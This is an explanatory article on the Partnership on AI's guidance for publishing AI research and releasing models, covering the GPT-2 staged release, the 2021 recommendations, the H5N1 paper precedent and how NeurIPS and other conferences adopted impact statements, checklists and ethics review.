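# The Partnership on AI's guidance on publishing AI research and releasing AI models

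## The Partnership on AI and the question of what to release

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation that brings technology companies together with civil society groups, universities and media organisations to write recommendations on how to develop and use artificial intelligence. Two of its documents deal with what AI developers should make public. One, from May 2021, covers the publication of AI research. The other, from October 2023 and extended in 2024, covers the deployment of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can serve as the base for many applications. Both documents are voluntary, even for developers that agree with them.

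### Members, money and the board

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, according to its tenth-anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*. When the group launched that September, Fortune (2016) reported that the founders were increasingly using AI to compete with one another. Apple had worked with the group from the beginning but did not become a member until January 2017, according to Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017).

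The membership has since grown to 142 organisations, according to the Partnership on AI's *Our Partners*. Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on the list in the Partnership's report on 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not, and it was not among the five organisations that the Partnership welcomed in April 2026. Its absence is a little odd, because one of its people sat on the committee that steered the 2023 guidance. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, also joined the Partnership's first board in 2017, when he was a researcher at OpenAI, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). The digital-rights group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020.

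The five founders and Apple initially funded the Partnership through multi-year grants. Companies still supply 53% of its funding and philanthropies 47%, according to the Partnership on AI's report on 2025. Every for-profit partner makes an annual contribution. In May, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a fund that several American foundations run together. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes the main corporate funding as general support that donors cannot earmark for a particular programme. This rule keeps a company from paying for a document it wants, but an organisation with this much corporate income may still be slow to recommend something all its corporate funders would dislike.

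The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. The board began with six of each, with Google and DeepMind alternating in one seat. A later revision, described in Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*, kept the balance, set a target of 18 directors and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders. After a change of chair in 2026, Partnership on AI's *Our Team* listed 17 directors. Seven were listed with companies (Amazon, Apple, Capital One, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and seven more came from universities, foundations and advocacy or research groups. The list showed no employer for the other three, who included the chair, Jatin Aythora, and Nicol Turner Lee. Elsewhere, the Partnership on AI had identified Aythora as the BBC's director of research and development and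 Turner Lee as the founder of the AI Equity Lab.

Directors approve the Partnership on AI's overall strategy and research framework but do not decide the content of individual projects. The Partnership says this is so that it can issue recommendations that run against the founding companies' profits. A company therefore cannot use its board seat to remove a passage it dislikes, but holding a seat does not oblige the company to follow that passage either. The Partnership lists adopting its recommendations as one of several ways partners can take part, alongside attending meetings and sharing resources with colleagues.

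### How the Partnership writes a document

The 2023 guidance followed the Partnership's usual process, in which partners develop recommendations with its programme and research staff. In December 2022 the Partnership formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023) lists committee members from the American Civil Liberties Union, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic investor), and research institutes in Canada, the United States and Britain. Working groups then gave advice, and the board consulted outside experts in July 2023.

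The Partnership on AI (2023) published the first version of its guidance in London on 24 October 2023, a few days before the British government's AI Safety Summit. It was a draft for public comment, and *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2023) gave readers until 15 January 2024 to respond. Respondents argued that as foundation models spread and become easier to adapt, responsibility for safety extends beyond model providers, the organisations that train models that others may build on. The Partnership on AI says this feedback led it to issue additional guidance on open models in 2024.

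OpenAI's decision about a single set of model weights prompted the work on research publication, which began less formally, with a dinner and a role-playing exercise.

### Model weights and kinds of release

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the file that contains them and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and this can change its behaviour a great deal. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall the copies, which will keep working even if it deletes its own file. The Partnership on AI says in a note to its guidance that, after an open release, the original developer is in effect unable to decommission the systems that other people build with the weights.

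Open release means making the weights available to the public. The 2023 guidance calls this "open access" and counts a model as open even if the developer charges for a commercial licence, because the category depends on who has the weights. In a restricted release, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface or hosted service that it controls. The developer can monitor how people use the model, limit how many requests they send, cut off a user, or withdraw the model.

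In a staged release, the developer releases a model or research result in steps and assesses each step before widening access. The stages may be increasingly large versions of a model or increasingly wide groups of users, and the last stage may well be an open release. This approach is attractive because a developer can move from restricted to open release at any time but cannot go back. The Partnership on AI's page for its publication project describes some related methods: holding research until safeguards exist, fixing a publication date in advance, or waiting for an outside event, such as a rival group coming close to the same result. It concedes that none of these will keep research out of the wrong hands permanently. They make misuse harder and delay it, but they also make it harder for other scientists to check or build on the work, because important parts are withheld.

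### GPT-2 and the dinner in March 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, then released larger versions over the next nine months.

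| Date (2019) | Size in parameters | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Released the smallest model and a paper |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Released this model and shared the two larger ones with selected partners |
| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) | Released this model and published a legal agreement for sharing models |
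| November | 1.5 billion | Released the full model with code and weights |

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped that fewer organisations would be able to publish such a model at first and that researchers would have time to discuss the consequences.

Many machine-learning researchers were unimpressed. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, records complaints that OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its results harder to verify, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start a norm. Commentators quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggested OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI".

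For some months other developers followed OpenAI's lead. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face had adopted a similar staged approach, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. This is decent evidence that a voluntary norm can influence laboratories. But by November, when OpenAI released the full model, others had already released larger ones.

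In support of the final release, OpenAI cited work by researchers at Cornell University, who had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version already public scored 6.72, so the last step seemed to add little risk. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. These findings do not settle whether the delay prevented any harm. The absence of visible misuse is equally consistent with a successful precaution and a model that was never very dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

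In early March 2019, between the first and second releases, the Partnership and OpenAI co-hosted a dinner to discuss whether laboratories should review research before publishing it. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes the event. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company, deciding whether to publish a breakthrough along with its paper, code, training data and trained model. The invented breakthroughs included a system for generating video and another for finding security holes in software.

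Participants doubted that one laboratory's review could prevent a result from becoming public, since others would probably reach it within months or years. They thought it more realistic to ask how long a delay would last and what people could do in that time. Computer security offered a partial model. Researchers who find a flaw in a program tell its maker and allow time for a repair before they publish, but AI researchers often have nobody to tell. As the Partnership on AI later observed, convincing fake video exploits a feature of human eyesight, which no vendor can patch.

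A short survey of 20 AI researchers followed, which Leibowicz and colleagues called unscientific. Some researchers wanted openness in almost all cases, some thought a review before publication might be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field did restrict publication, it should use common standards rather than leave each organisation to invent its own.

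That second result led to a research collaboration on publication norms between OpenAI and the Partnership. It began in June 2019 and eventually produced the six recommendations of 2021. On the project's page, the Partnership explained why restraint by a single laboratory tends to fail. If the laboratory delays a system to work on safeguards, a competitor might use the delay to launch a similar system without them. The Partnership also saw a risk that a company might use responsible publication as a pretext for protecting commercial secrets.

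### Voluntary norms and binding limits

A voluntary norm is a stated expectation of conduct that carries no formal penalty when someone ignores it. A binding release limit is a rule that forbids a release under stated conditions and that someone has the power to enforce. Four features make the difference:

- **A defined trigger.** The rule identifies the condition that forbids release, for example a given result on a given test, clearly enough that two people would agree on whether a model has met it.
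- **A commitment.** The developer has accepted the rule before the case arises, or the law imposes it.
- **Monitoring.** Someone other than the developer can find out whether the condition holds and what the developer did about it.
- **A penalty.** A developer that releases anyway loses something, such as money, a contract or the right to operate.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 had little of this. OpenAI set no trigger. It weighed considerations such as how easily others could replicate the model and how much demand there was for good uses, and said it remained uncertain about some of them. It promised to discuss its strategy again after six months and did so, but it never committed to withholding the model if the research went badly. Four outside research organisations examined the full model before its release, but they did so as OpenAI's partners, and the decision remained OpenAI's. No outside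 body could have punished OpenAI for publishing everything in February.

Binding terms are possible on a smaller scale. The legal agreement that OpenAI drew up in August 2019 for sharing models is a contract rather than a voluntary norm. The Partnership on AI suggests that researchers could also attach conditions to their work through a licence or contractual clause, such as a ban on passing a model to third parties without permission, though it warns that such conditions are hard to enforce. It also imagines a case in which the binding rule favours openness. A team chooses not to publish its training data because it thinks doing so would be irresponsible, and a conference rejects the paper because its policy requires authors to make all data public.

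The Partnership on AI called its 2023 guidelines a "normative baseline" and defined their baseline practices as suggested minimums. It did not present the guidance as binding, and while preparing the text it said that it meant the document to complement regulation rather than replace it.

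## The 2021 recommendations on publishing AI research

The collaboration that followed the 2019 dinner led to six recommendations, which the Partnership on AI published in May 2021 in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. Rosie Campbell of the Partnership's staff led the writing, and people from Google, Lancaster University, the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* and several policy groups contributed. The Partnership told readers not to take the text as the view of any member organisation, so helping to write it did not commit a company to anything.

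The recommendations deal with the downstream consequences of research, meaning its eventual effects on society, including accidents and misuse. They cover journal papers, preprints, blog posts and open-source code. During two years of meetings, the Partnership had found that some researchers thought these consequences were not their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. It concluded that researchers bear some responsibility, partly because people fund AI research for the effects it may have.

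| Who acts | What the Partnership recommends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report additional information in papers | When writing up the work |
| Individual researchers | Make it normal to discuss consequences | Throughout the research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences | From the first idea onwards |
| Research leaders | Commend people who identify possible harms | Whenever someone raises a concern |
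| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors discuss consequences | During peer review |
| Conferences and journals | Send risky papers to a separate review | When a risky paper otherwise merits acceptance |

The Partnership gives video manipulation as an example of clearly risky research but does not follow a case from start to finish. In a hypothetical case, a university team wants to build software that takes a single photograph of a person and puts that person's face, moving naturally, into a video of someone else.

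### Researchers

The Partnership on AI wants researchers to report three things in their papers, even if a conference does not require them: what the work contributes and what it is for, what its consequences may be, and how much computing power it used. Readers often cannot tell whether a paper claims a small improvement on a standard test or an entirely new technique. Stating the purpose is especially useful for risky work, because nobody can weigh benefits that the paper does not describe. The video team would explain that film studios could use its software for digital effects. It would also acknowledge that people could make sexual deepfakes of someone without their consent, and point to any algorithms that can detect manipulated footage.

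The Partnership says that authors' original reflection on consequences should be proportional to the paper's contribution. Any work that makes facial recognition more accurate, for example, carries the risk that someone will use it for questionable surveillance, and if every author repeats this, the discussions become generic. The Partnership therefore suggests that authors focus on what their own work newly makes possible and cite a fuller discussion of the rest. A short statement with a citation may be enough for an incremental advance, while a major advance calls for a more substantial discussion.

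If the video team had only sharpened the picture in existing face-swapping software, it could cite earlier work on deepfakes and add a sentence or two. But if existing methods need several minutes of footage of the target and the team's method needs one photograph, almost anyone with a picture online becomes a potential target, rather than mainly politicians and actors. The team should discuss that change at length.

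How close the research is to an application also matters. A new method of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, could be used in almost any product, so its authors can say little about particular harms. Software that predicts people's social or economic behaviour has narrower uses, many of which could be high-stakes.

The proportionality rule works less well when a dangerous capability arrives gradually. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, call this the "slow drip problem". Research can advance so continuously that nobody can say where it became dangerous. Ten small improvements to video software might each need only a short statement, even though together they make convincing fakes cheap to produce. The Partnership on AI concedes in a footnote that a small improvement can push a harmful technology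 past a tipping point into widespread use. It would leave such papers to the separate risk review, because asking authors to list well-known harms again achieves little.

Papers should report how much computing power the work used, for three reasons. Other scientists need the figure to reproduce the work, and it helps people estimate the environmental impact. It also helps them judge what someone else would need to train a similar model, and therefore how easily a malicious actor could copy the work. Many more people could copy the video team's model if it was trained over a weekend on one graphics card than if training took several hundred specialised chips a month.

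Still, the figure is a limited guide to the risk of misuse. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that malicious actors must notice that a capability could help them, have the skills to use it, and find it worthwhile. Fraudsters who already run telephone scams could add a cloned voice without changing much else. And if the team publishes the trained model itself, the cost of training hardly matters, because nobody has to repeat the training.

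The Partnership also wants researchers to discuss consequences throughout a project, not just when they write the paper. They can hold a seminar, ask colleagues and supervisors what worries them, or work with people from other disciplines. They can also try design fiction, which means inventing products or stories from a future in which people use the research. In one of the prompts on the Partnership's project page, researchers imagine that an assistant approaches their desk two weeks after publication with a look of shock and dread, and they have to work out what happened.

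The video team might realise from an exercise like this that its software never checks whether the person in the photograph has agreed to appear. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, the voice-cloning company Lyrebird dealt with a similar problem by making users speak particular phrases, so that they could not submit an old recording of someone else. The team could similarly require a live recording, or add a watermark that identifies the video as altered. Neither measure is perfect, and people with the code may be able to remove both.

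### Research leaders

The Partnership on AI recommends that heads of laboratories, managers and principal investigators create opportunities to review a project's consequences at several points, including while the team is still forming its ideas. These reviews could be a standard approval process or just a regular conversation. It recommends a more thorough review for work that may have high-stakes uses or is likely to advance the state of the art significantly.

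The Partnership suggests consulting people from vulnerable groups, adding a social scientist to the team, and bringing in an ethics specialist for hard cases. It also describes an exercise in which some participants think of harmful uses while others devise ways to prevent them. It says leaders should ideally publish how their review works. Some companies already had internal reviews in 2021, but disclosed so little about them that outsiders often could not tell whether the reviews considered effects on society.

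An early review is useful mainly because a plan is easier to change than a finished paper. The head of the video laboratory could ask about misuse before anyone writes code. The team might then design the software to work only with the faces of actors who have given consent, or build a detector alongside it. The Partnership expects that conferences and journals will rarely need to withhold a paper if teams do this well.

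The Partnership considered institutional review boards as a model. In the United States, these boards protect people who take part in federally funded research. But companies pay for much AI research, so the boards often have no authority over it. They also generally look at risks to participants rather than to society, differ between countries, and cost a lot to run. The informal reviews that the Partnership prefers are less rigorous, and it accepts that they may not catch every risk at first.

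Leaders who review research carefully may also deter some researchers from joining them. On its project page, the Partnership on AI imagines a talented young researcher who chooses an employer without a review process because publishing everything will help their career.

The other recommendation for leaders is to commend people who identify possible harms. The Partnership on AI explains that researchers have several reasons to keep quiet. A funder might withdraw, a conference might reject the paper on ethical grounds, the public might react angrily, or a rival might publish first while a review drags on. Suppose a doctoral student on the video team finds that the software works well on pictures from social media and warns that people could use it to harass former partners. Her supervisor should thank her and treat the discovery as a contribution to the project, even if it delays the paper.

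The Partnership does not say what this recognition should consist of, and praise from a supervisor may not make up for a lost publication. On the project page, the Partnership considers some more tangible rewards. For example, researchers could receive professional credit for pointing out overlooked risks in online discussions. Those who delay a paper could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that can later prove what the paper contained, or ask a journal to confirm the date of the work.

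### Conferences and journals

Conferences and journals have some leverage over researchers, because publication leads to jobs, grants and tenure. The Partnership on AI recommends that they make the discussion of consequences part of ordinary peer review. They could ask for supplementary material, let authors discuss consequences in the body of the paper, or require a separate impact statement, as the NeurIPS machine-learning conference did in 2020. They may also need to relax their page limits.

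Reviewers would judge this discussion by its breadth, depth, relevance and citations, much as they judge a paper's treatment of earlier research. If the video team wrote three paragraphs about cinema and one line about abuse, the reviewers would ask for more about abuse and consider the omission when assessing the paper. But they would not decide whether the software is too dangerous to publish.

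That decision calls for a different kind of expertise, so the Partnership's last recommendation is a separate review by a diverse group of experts from several disciplines. They would review papers that someone has flagged as posing a significant risk but that otherwise meet the standard for acceptance. They would first look for a way to publish the work in some form. The Partnership lists redaction, staged release and restricting the code to vetted people as examples of what they could choose. It doesn't list withholding the paper, but it says elsewhere in the recommendation that a journal or conference may have to consider whether potential harms warrant doing so.

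The team might redact the video paper by leaving out the steps that make a single photograph sufficient, while still publishing the results and the advice on detection. In a staged release, the team could start with a version that produces small, blurry videos and see what people do with it. The experts might also let the team publish the paper but give the code only to people who build deepfake detectors. If none of this reduced the danger enough, the conference could decline to publish.

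Some evidence suggests that keeping code private helps prevent harmful use. Face2Face, a system for changing a person's expression in a video in real time, had existed for three years by 2019. Ovadya and Whittlestone report that its creators had not shared their code and that nobody had turned the technique into an easily usable product. They think this made harmful use vastly less likely. But this is only one case, and other face-swapping tools were already available to people who wanted to harass someone.

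Vetting applicants is difficult. The Partnership on AI notes that anyone can claim to be working on detection, that checking such claims may take a lot of resources, and that the people who check them may be accused of gatekeeping. In 2019, researchers who wanted to share a sensitive model often vetted applicants by searching for them on Google, a method Ovadya and Whittlestone describe as error-prone. Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed funding a proper vetting system, but the 2021 recommendations do not assign anyone to run one.

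The experts should not base their decision solely on the risks that the authors have listed, because that would penalize authors for being honest. Suppose two teams submit equally dangerous video software, and one describes six ways to abuse it while the other mentions only one. If the experts counted the listed harms, they would treat the candid team more severely, and later teams would list fewer risks. The Partnership on AI wants conferences to reward authors for identifying risks thoroughly, and it warns reviewers that even an honest list may leave out something important.

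Ovadya and Whittlestone also point out a difficulty with any review of individual papers, which is that two pieces of research that look harmless can become dangerous when somebody combines them. One expert panel might approve the video software because its fakes are silent, and another might approve a voice-cloning method because it produces no pictures.

The separate review would be the most restrictive part of the 2021 scheme, but it falls far short of a binding limit on release. The Partnership does not define a significant risk or say who should flag a paper, and it leaves the details to each conference or journal because they vary so much. A conference also cannot stop authors from posting their paper and code on their own website. The recommendations do not mention model weights. The Partnership suggests on its project page that researchers could release a smaller or altered version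 of a trained model, or offer access through an interface, but it leaves these choices to the researchers.

### The narrow case for withholding

The Partnership on AI says the responsible approach for most research is to publish as widely as possible, so that society can benefit and other people can find and reduce any harms. It reserves redaction and staged release for "rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of open publication." Most of the six recommendations therefore ask researchers to disclose more than they did before.

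Openness also has practical benefits for safety. In the video example, people who build detectors would probably want as many samples of the new fakes as possible, and a secretive team would make their work harder.

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) explains why people who accept all this can still disagree about a particular paper. They may disagree about whether malicious people misusing open research is a greater danger than secrecy concentrating power in a few wealthy groups. They may also disagree about whether restrictions work, which the guests at the 2019 dinner had doubted. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon also has a reason to practise restraint now, even if current systems do not require it.

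A conference deciding on a single paper probably most needs to know how long a delay would last. The Partnership on AI therefore tells researchers to ask how soon another group is likely to make the same discovery.

Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that most laboratories sometimes withhold parts of their working systems, often for practical or commercial reasons. This makes it hard to tell whether a company is being careful or just secretive. They suggest that established procedures and institutions could keep laboratories from using the risk of misuse as a pretext for withholding work. The Partnership's separate review might help with this if conferences adopted it.

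### Risk levels, deployment and an advisory body

The Partnership on AI left several of the harder tasks for later. One was to sort AI research into risk levels, similar to the biosafety levels that tell laboratories what precautions to take with different microorganisms. It listed some features that might put research at a higher level:

- It makes an activity vastly easier to carry out on a large scale.
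- It affects vulnerable communities or involves protected characteristics such as race.
- It is a significant advance in a contentious field.
- It departs radically from common machine-learning designs.
- It makes it possible to impersonate people or human abilities.
- Its applications could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or damage institutions.

The video software would match at least two of these descriptions, since it impersonates people and makes fakes easier to produce in bulk. But the Partnership did not say how many of these features would make a paper high-risk, or what should happen at each level of risk. A high-risk paper would receive more scrutiny, though the Partnership stressed that such research is not inherently problematic.

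It also left open how companies should deploy AI products. The Partnership found nothing in AI as well established as aviation's safety standards, methods for analysing risk and ways to hold people accountable. It encouraged companies to develop and test shared protocols, and returned to the subject in its 2023 guidance.

The last of these tasks was to explore whether AI needs an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government on biological research that people could misuse. The US government created that board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, and the Partnership hoped that the AI community would consider a similar body before a disaster happened. But the Partnership was unsure how much such a body could achieve, because of what had happened with two papers on bird flu.

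### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those with known infections. Both groups had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. The biosecurity board debated the papers for five and a half weeks, through hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In November, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

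This advice was not binding, as official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show. The journals still delayed publication, and in January 2012 the researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in some of their work.

In February, 22 participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that redaction was not viable for these papers. The researchers had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. Public-health laboratories needed the missing details to watch for dangerous mutations, but nobody had a practical way to share them confidentially.

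The board met again at the end of March to review revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority now thought the information would not immediately help anyone cause harm, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. These members also worried that secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could enable misuse in the near term and doubted that health authorities would benefit soon. In April, the US government accepted the majority's advice.

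The Partnership on AI notes that, because the board reversed its position, it is uncertain whether anyone would have followed the original advice. This is fair, but the journals did wait for months, which suggests that an advisory body can at least delay publication. The reversal was also partly due to new information, so it does not show that the board simply gave in to pressure.

The episode raises more doubt about redaction and vetted access, two measures the Partnership suggests for risky AI papers. Machine-learning researchers also build on widely known methods, so they may be able to guess what a redacted paper leaves out. Biologists could not quickly set up a way to share the details with only the right people, even with a national board and the World Health Organization involved. An AI conference would have fewer resources and perhaps only a few weeks to set one up.

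Biologists later moved closer to binding rules, but mostly at an earlier stage of research. A federal policy issued in March 2012 covered research with any of 15 named agents and toxins if it was likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. If other measures were not enough, agencies could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or withdraw funding. These criteria were much clearer than the Partnership's list of risk factors, and the government could penalize researchers because it funded their work.

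In July 2026, the US government adopted a stricter policy that prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that could, for example, make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible and have serious consequences for society. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, reports that researchers and their institutions must attest that their proposals do not include such work, and that agencies had 90 days to set up an independent review board. ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the government does not intend the policy to impede publication. The comparison suggests that the power to fund research is a stronger basis for a rule than the power to review a finished paper. Because so much AI research is private, a government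 would need another form of leverage over it.

The biosecurity board is now also charged with advising on AI models and datasets that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including whether to release them, according to NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. The page lists no meeting after November 2024.

### Costs and the Partnership's replies

The Partnership on AI devotes several pages to the problems its recommendations could cause. The recommendations take time from researchers who are already rushing to meet deadlines and from reviewers who are overstretched. The Partnership proposes a database of experts to help with reviews, but it acknowledges that reviewing is usually unpaid and that experts from outside the field may not have employers who support it. It also expects resentment if reviews are slow, decisions seem arbitrary or researchers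 feel that the process is a formality. It generally suggests trying the recommendations, measuring the burdens they create and revising them.

A review could also give the video team and its reviewers a false sense of security, making them less alert to harms they missed. The Partnership recommends continued reflection as the research develops, rather than a single evaluation. This is sensible, but a conference has little reason to return to a paper after publishing it, and the Partnership does not assign the task to anyone else.

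Authors may conceal serious risks to avoid rejection, and companies may write at length about minor problems to distract from those in their main business. The Partnership responds that reviewers should not rely only on the authors' account. This helps only if reviewers have the time and knowledge to find risks themselves. The proportionality rule also gives authors a reason to play down their contribution, since doing so can reduce their obligations. The Partnership offers no specific remedy, but authors also have to persuade reviewers that their work is new and significant, which probably limits how much they play it down.

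A frank discussion of misuse might help people who want to cause harm. The Partnership suggests that authors could submit the full discussion for review and redact the dangerous parts before publication. Redaction would keep some harmful ideas from people who might use them, but also from people who could prepare for them. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of voice cloning. Criminals might learn from publicity to use it for fraud, but public concern might also push telephone companies to make it harder to fake a caller's number.

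The Partnership also worries about the loss of openness. Researchers might avoid fundamental work that has no obvious social benefit, although such work has produced many of the advantages people now enjoy. Reviewers might also misjudge harmless research and reject it. The Partnership therefore limits restrictions to rare cases and asks the community to keep reassessing the trade-off.

People in different cultures, or with different attitudes to risk, will disagree about which papers are too dangerous. The Partnership on AI recommends more discussion at conferences and suggests human rights law as a common reference. It also points out that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree about which papers are good enough. The analogy is weaker for dangerous research, because a dangerous method becomes public as soon as a single journal publishes it, while wrongly accepting a poor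 paper usually does little damage. The Partnership on AI's project page recalls a 2018 case in which a journal published a description of how to synthesise horsepox, despite warnings from microbiologists that the information could help someone bring back smallpox.

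## What conferences and laboratories did with the 2021 recommendations

Conferences now do a fair amount of what the Partnership on AI recommended in May 2021. But they seem to have taken most of these practices from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which had started introducing them in 2020. There is less evidence about laboratories, but it also suggests that NeurIPS was the main influence.

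### What NeurIPS was already doing

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering harms as well as benefits. A forum post from the time, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, quotes a warning that NeurIPS might reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was.

Reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, NeurIPS passed it to a pool of 22 people with expertise in subjects such as ethics and AI policy. They examined 13 papers. NeurIPS rejected four and conditionally accepted seven, according to the organisers' summary in *The Ethics Board* (2021). Some of the seven needed a clearer discussion of risks, while others needed larger changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The Partnership recommended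 a very similar separate review the following May, also for papers that otherwise merited acceptance.

NeurIPS announced a paper checklist on 26 March 2021, about six weeks before the Partnership published its recommendations. The Partnership pointed to the checklist as a template for researchers, so its recommendations did not inspire the checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the conference's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), credited several other efforts, including an earlier reproducibility checklist, templates for documenting datasets and models, and another conference's ethics review questions.

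The Partnership can reasonably claim some influence before its paper came out. At NeurIPS 2020, it co-hosted a day-long workshop on the broader impacts of AI research. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Campbell, 2021) lists a panel on ethical oversight in peer review that included Iason Gabriel, who chaired the new ethics review. Beygelzimer and colleagues say they drew on the workshop's discussions and a survey of authors when designing the checklist. In 2022, NeurIPS was still directing authors to the workshop's materials. The Partnership probably shaped conference practice more by helping to run the workshop than by publishing the six recommendations.

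### From impact statements to checklists

Many authors treated the 2020 NeurIPS statement as a formality. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers anonymously online, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. Most wrote their statements without help from anyone but their co-authors, and a large majority spent less than two hours on them. More than 75% of those who had submitted believed that NeurIPS had not taken the statements into account at all. One respondent said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others found the exercise valuable, and 92% said that examples of good statements would have helped.

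Abuhamad and Rheault recruited their small sample through mailing lists and social media, so it may over-represent people with strong opinions. The Partnership on AI still cited the survey in 2021 when it described how unprepared some researchers felt. It also cited Prunkl and colleagues' *Institutionalizing ethics in AI through broader impact requirements* (2021) on why researchers are nonetheless well placed to anticipate risks.

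The survey is now mostly of historical interest, because NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Under the 2021 checklist, authors answered a list of questions with "yes", "no" or "n/a", including one about negative effects on society. They could discuss these effects anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit, unlike the 2020 statement. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine to make room, but authors could also use the extra page for more results.

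Beygelzimer and colleagues promised to tell reviewers that "no" was sometimes an acceptable answer and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harms. A few weeks later, the Partnership gave conferences similar advice about openness.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, based its 2024 paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for several conferences on language processing, says its checklist is also largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS version. It includes a question about computing power, one of the three things the Partnership wanted papers to report, but the question probably comes from older work on reproducibility.

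The best recent evidence on how authors use these checklists comes from EMNLP, a language-processing conference. In 2025 it began publishing each accepted paper's answers as an appendix (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 73,922 answers from 3,214 of these papers. Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to extract the answers, then checked a sample of 71 papers by hand and found three errors.

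By their count, 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. Authors did considerably better on the questions about reproducibility. When main-track authors answered "no" to a question that called for an explanation, 44.9% of the explanations were missing or no longer than ten words. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

The word count is a crude measure, since it would class a short answer such as "our data contain no personal information" as a poor explanation. The figure on risks is more informative, though a paper on grammar or evaluation methods may have few risks to discuss. Some authors who answered "yes" referred readers to a limitations section that covered only technical details. EMNLP had accepted all these papers, so leaving out the risks evidently did not prevent publication.

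### Ethics review since 2021

NeurIPS has greatly expanded its ethics review, partly because the conference has grown. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged for ethics review | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed (only those with strong technical reviews) | 22 |
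| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 105 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 128 |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 396 |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 377 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not given in the fact sheet | 641 |

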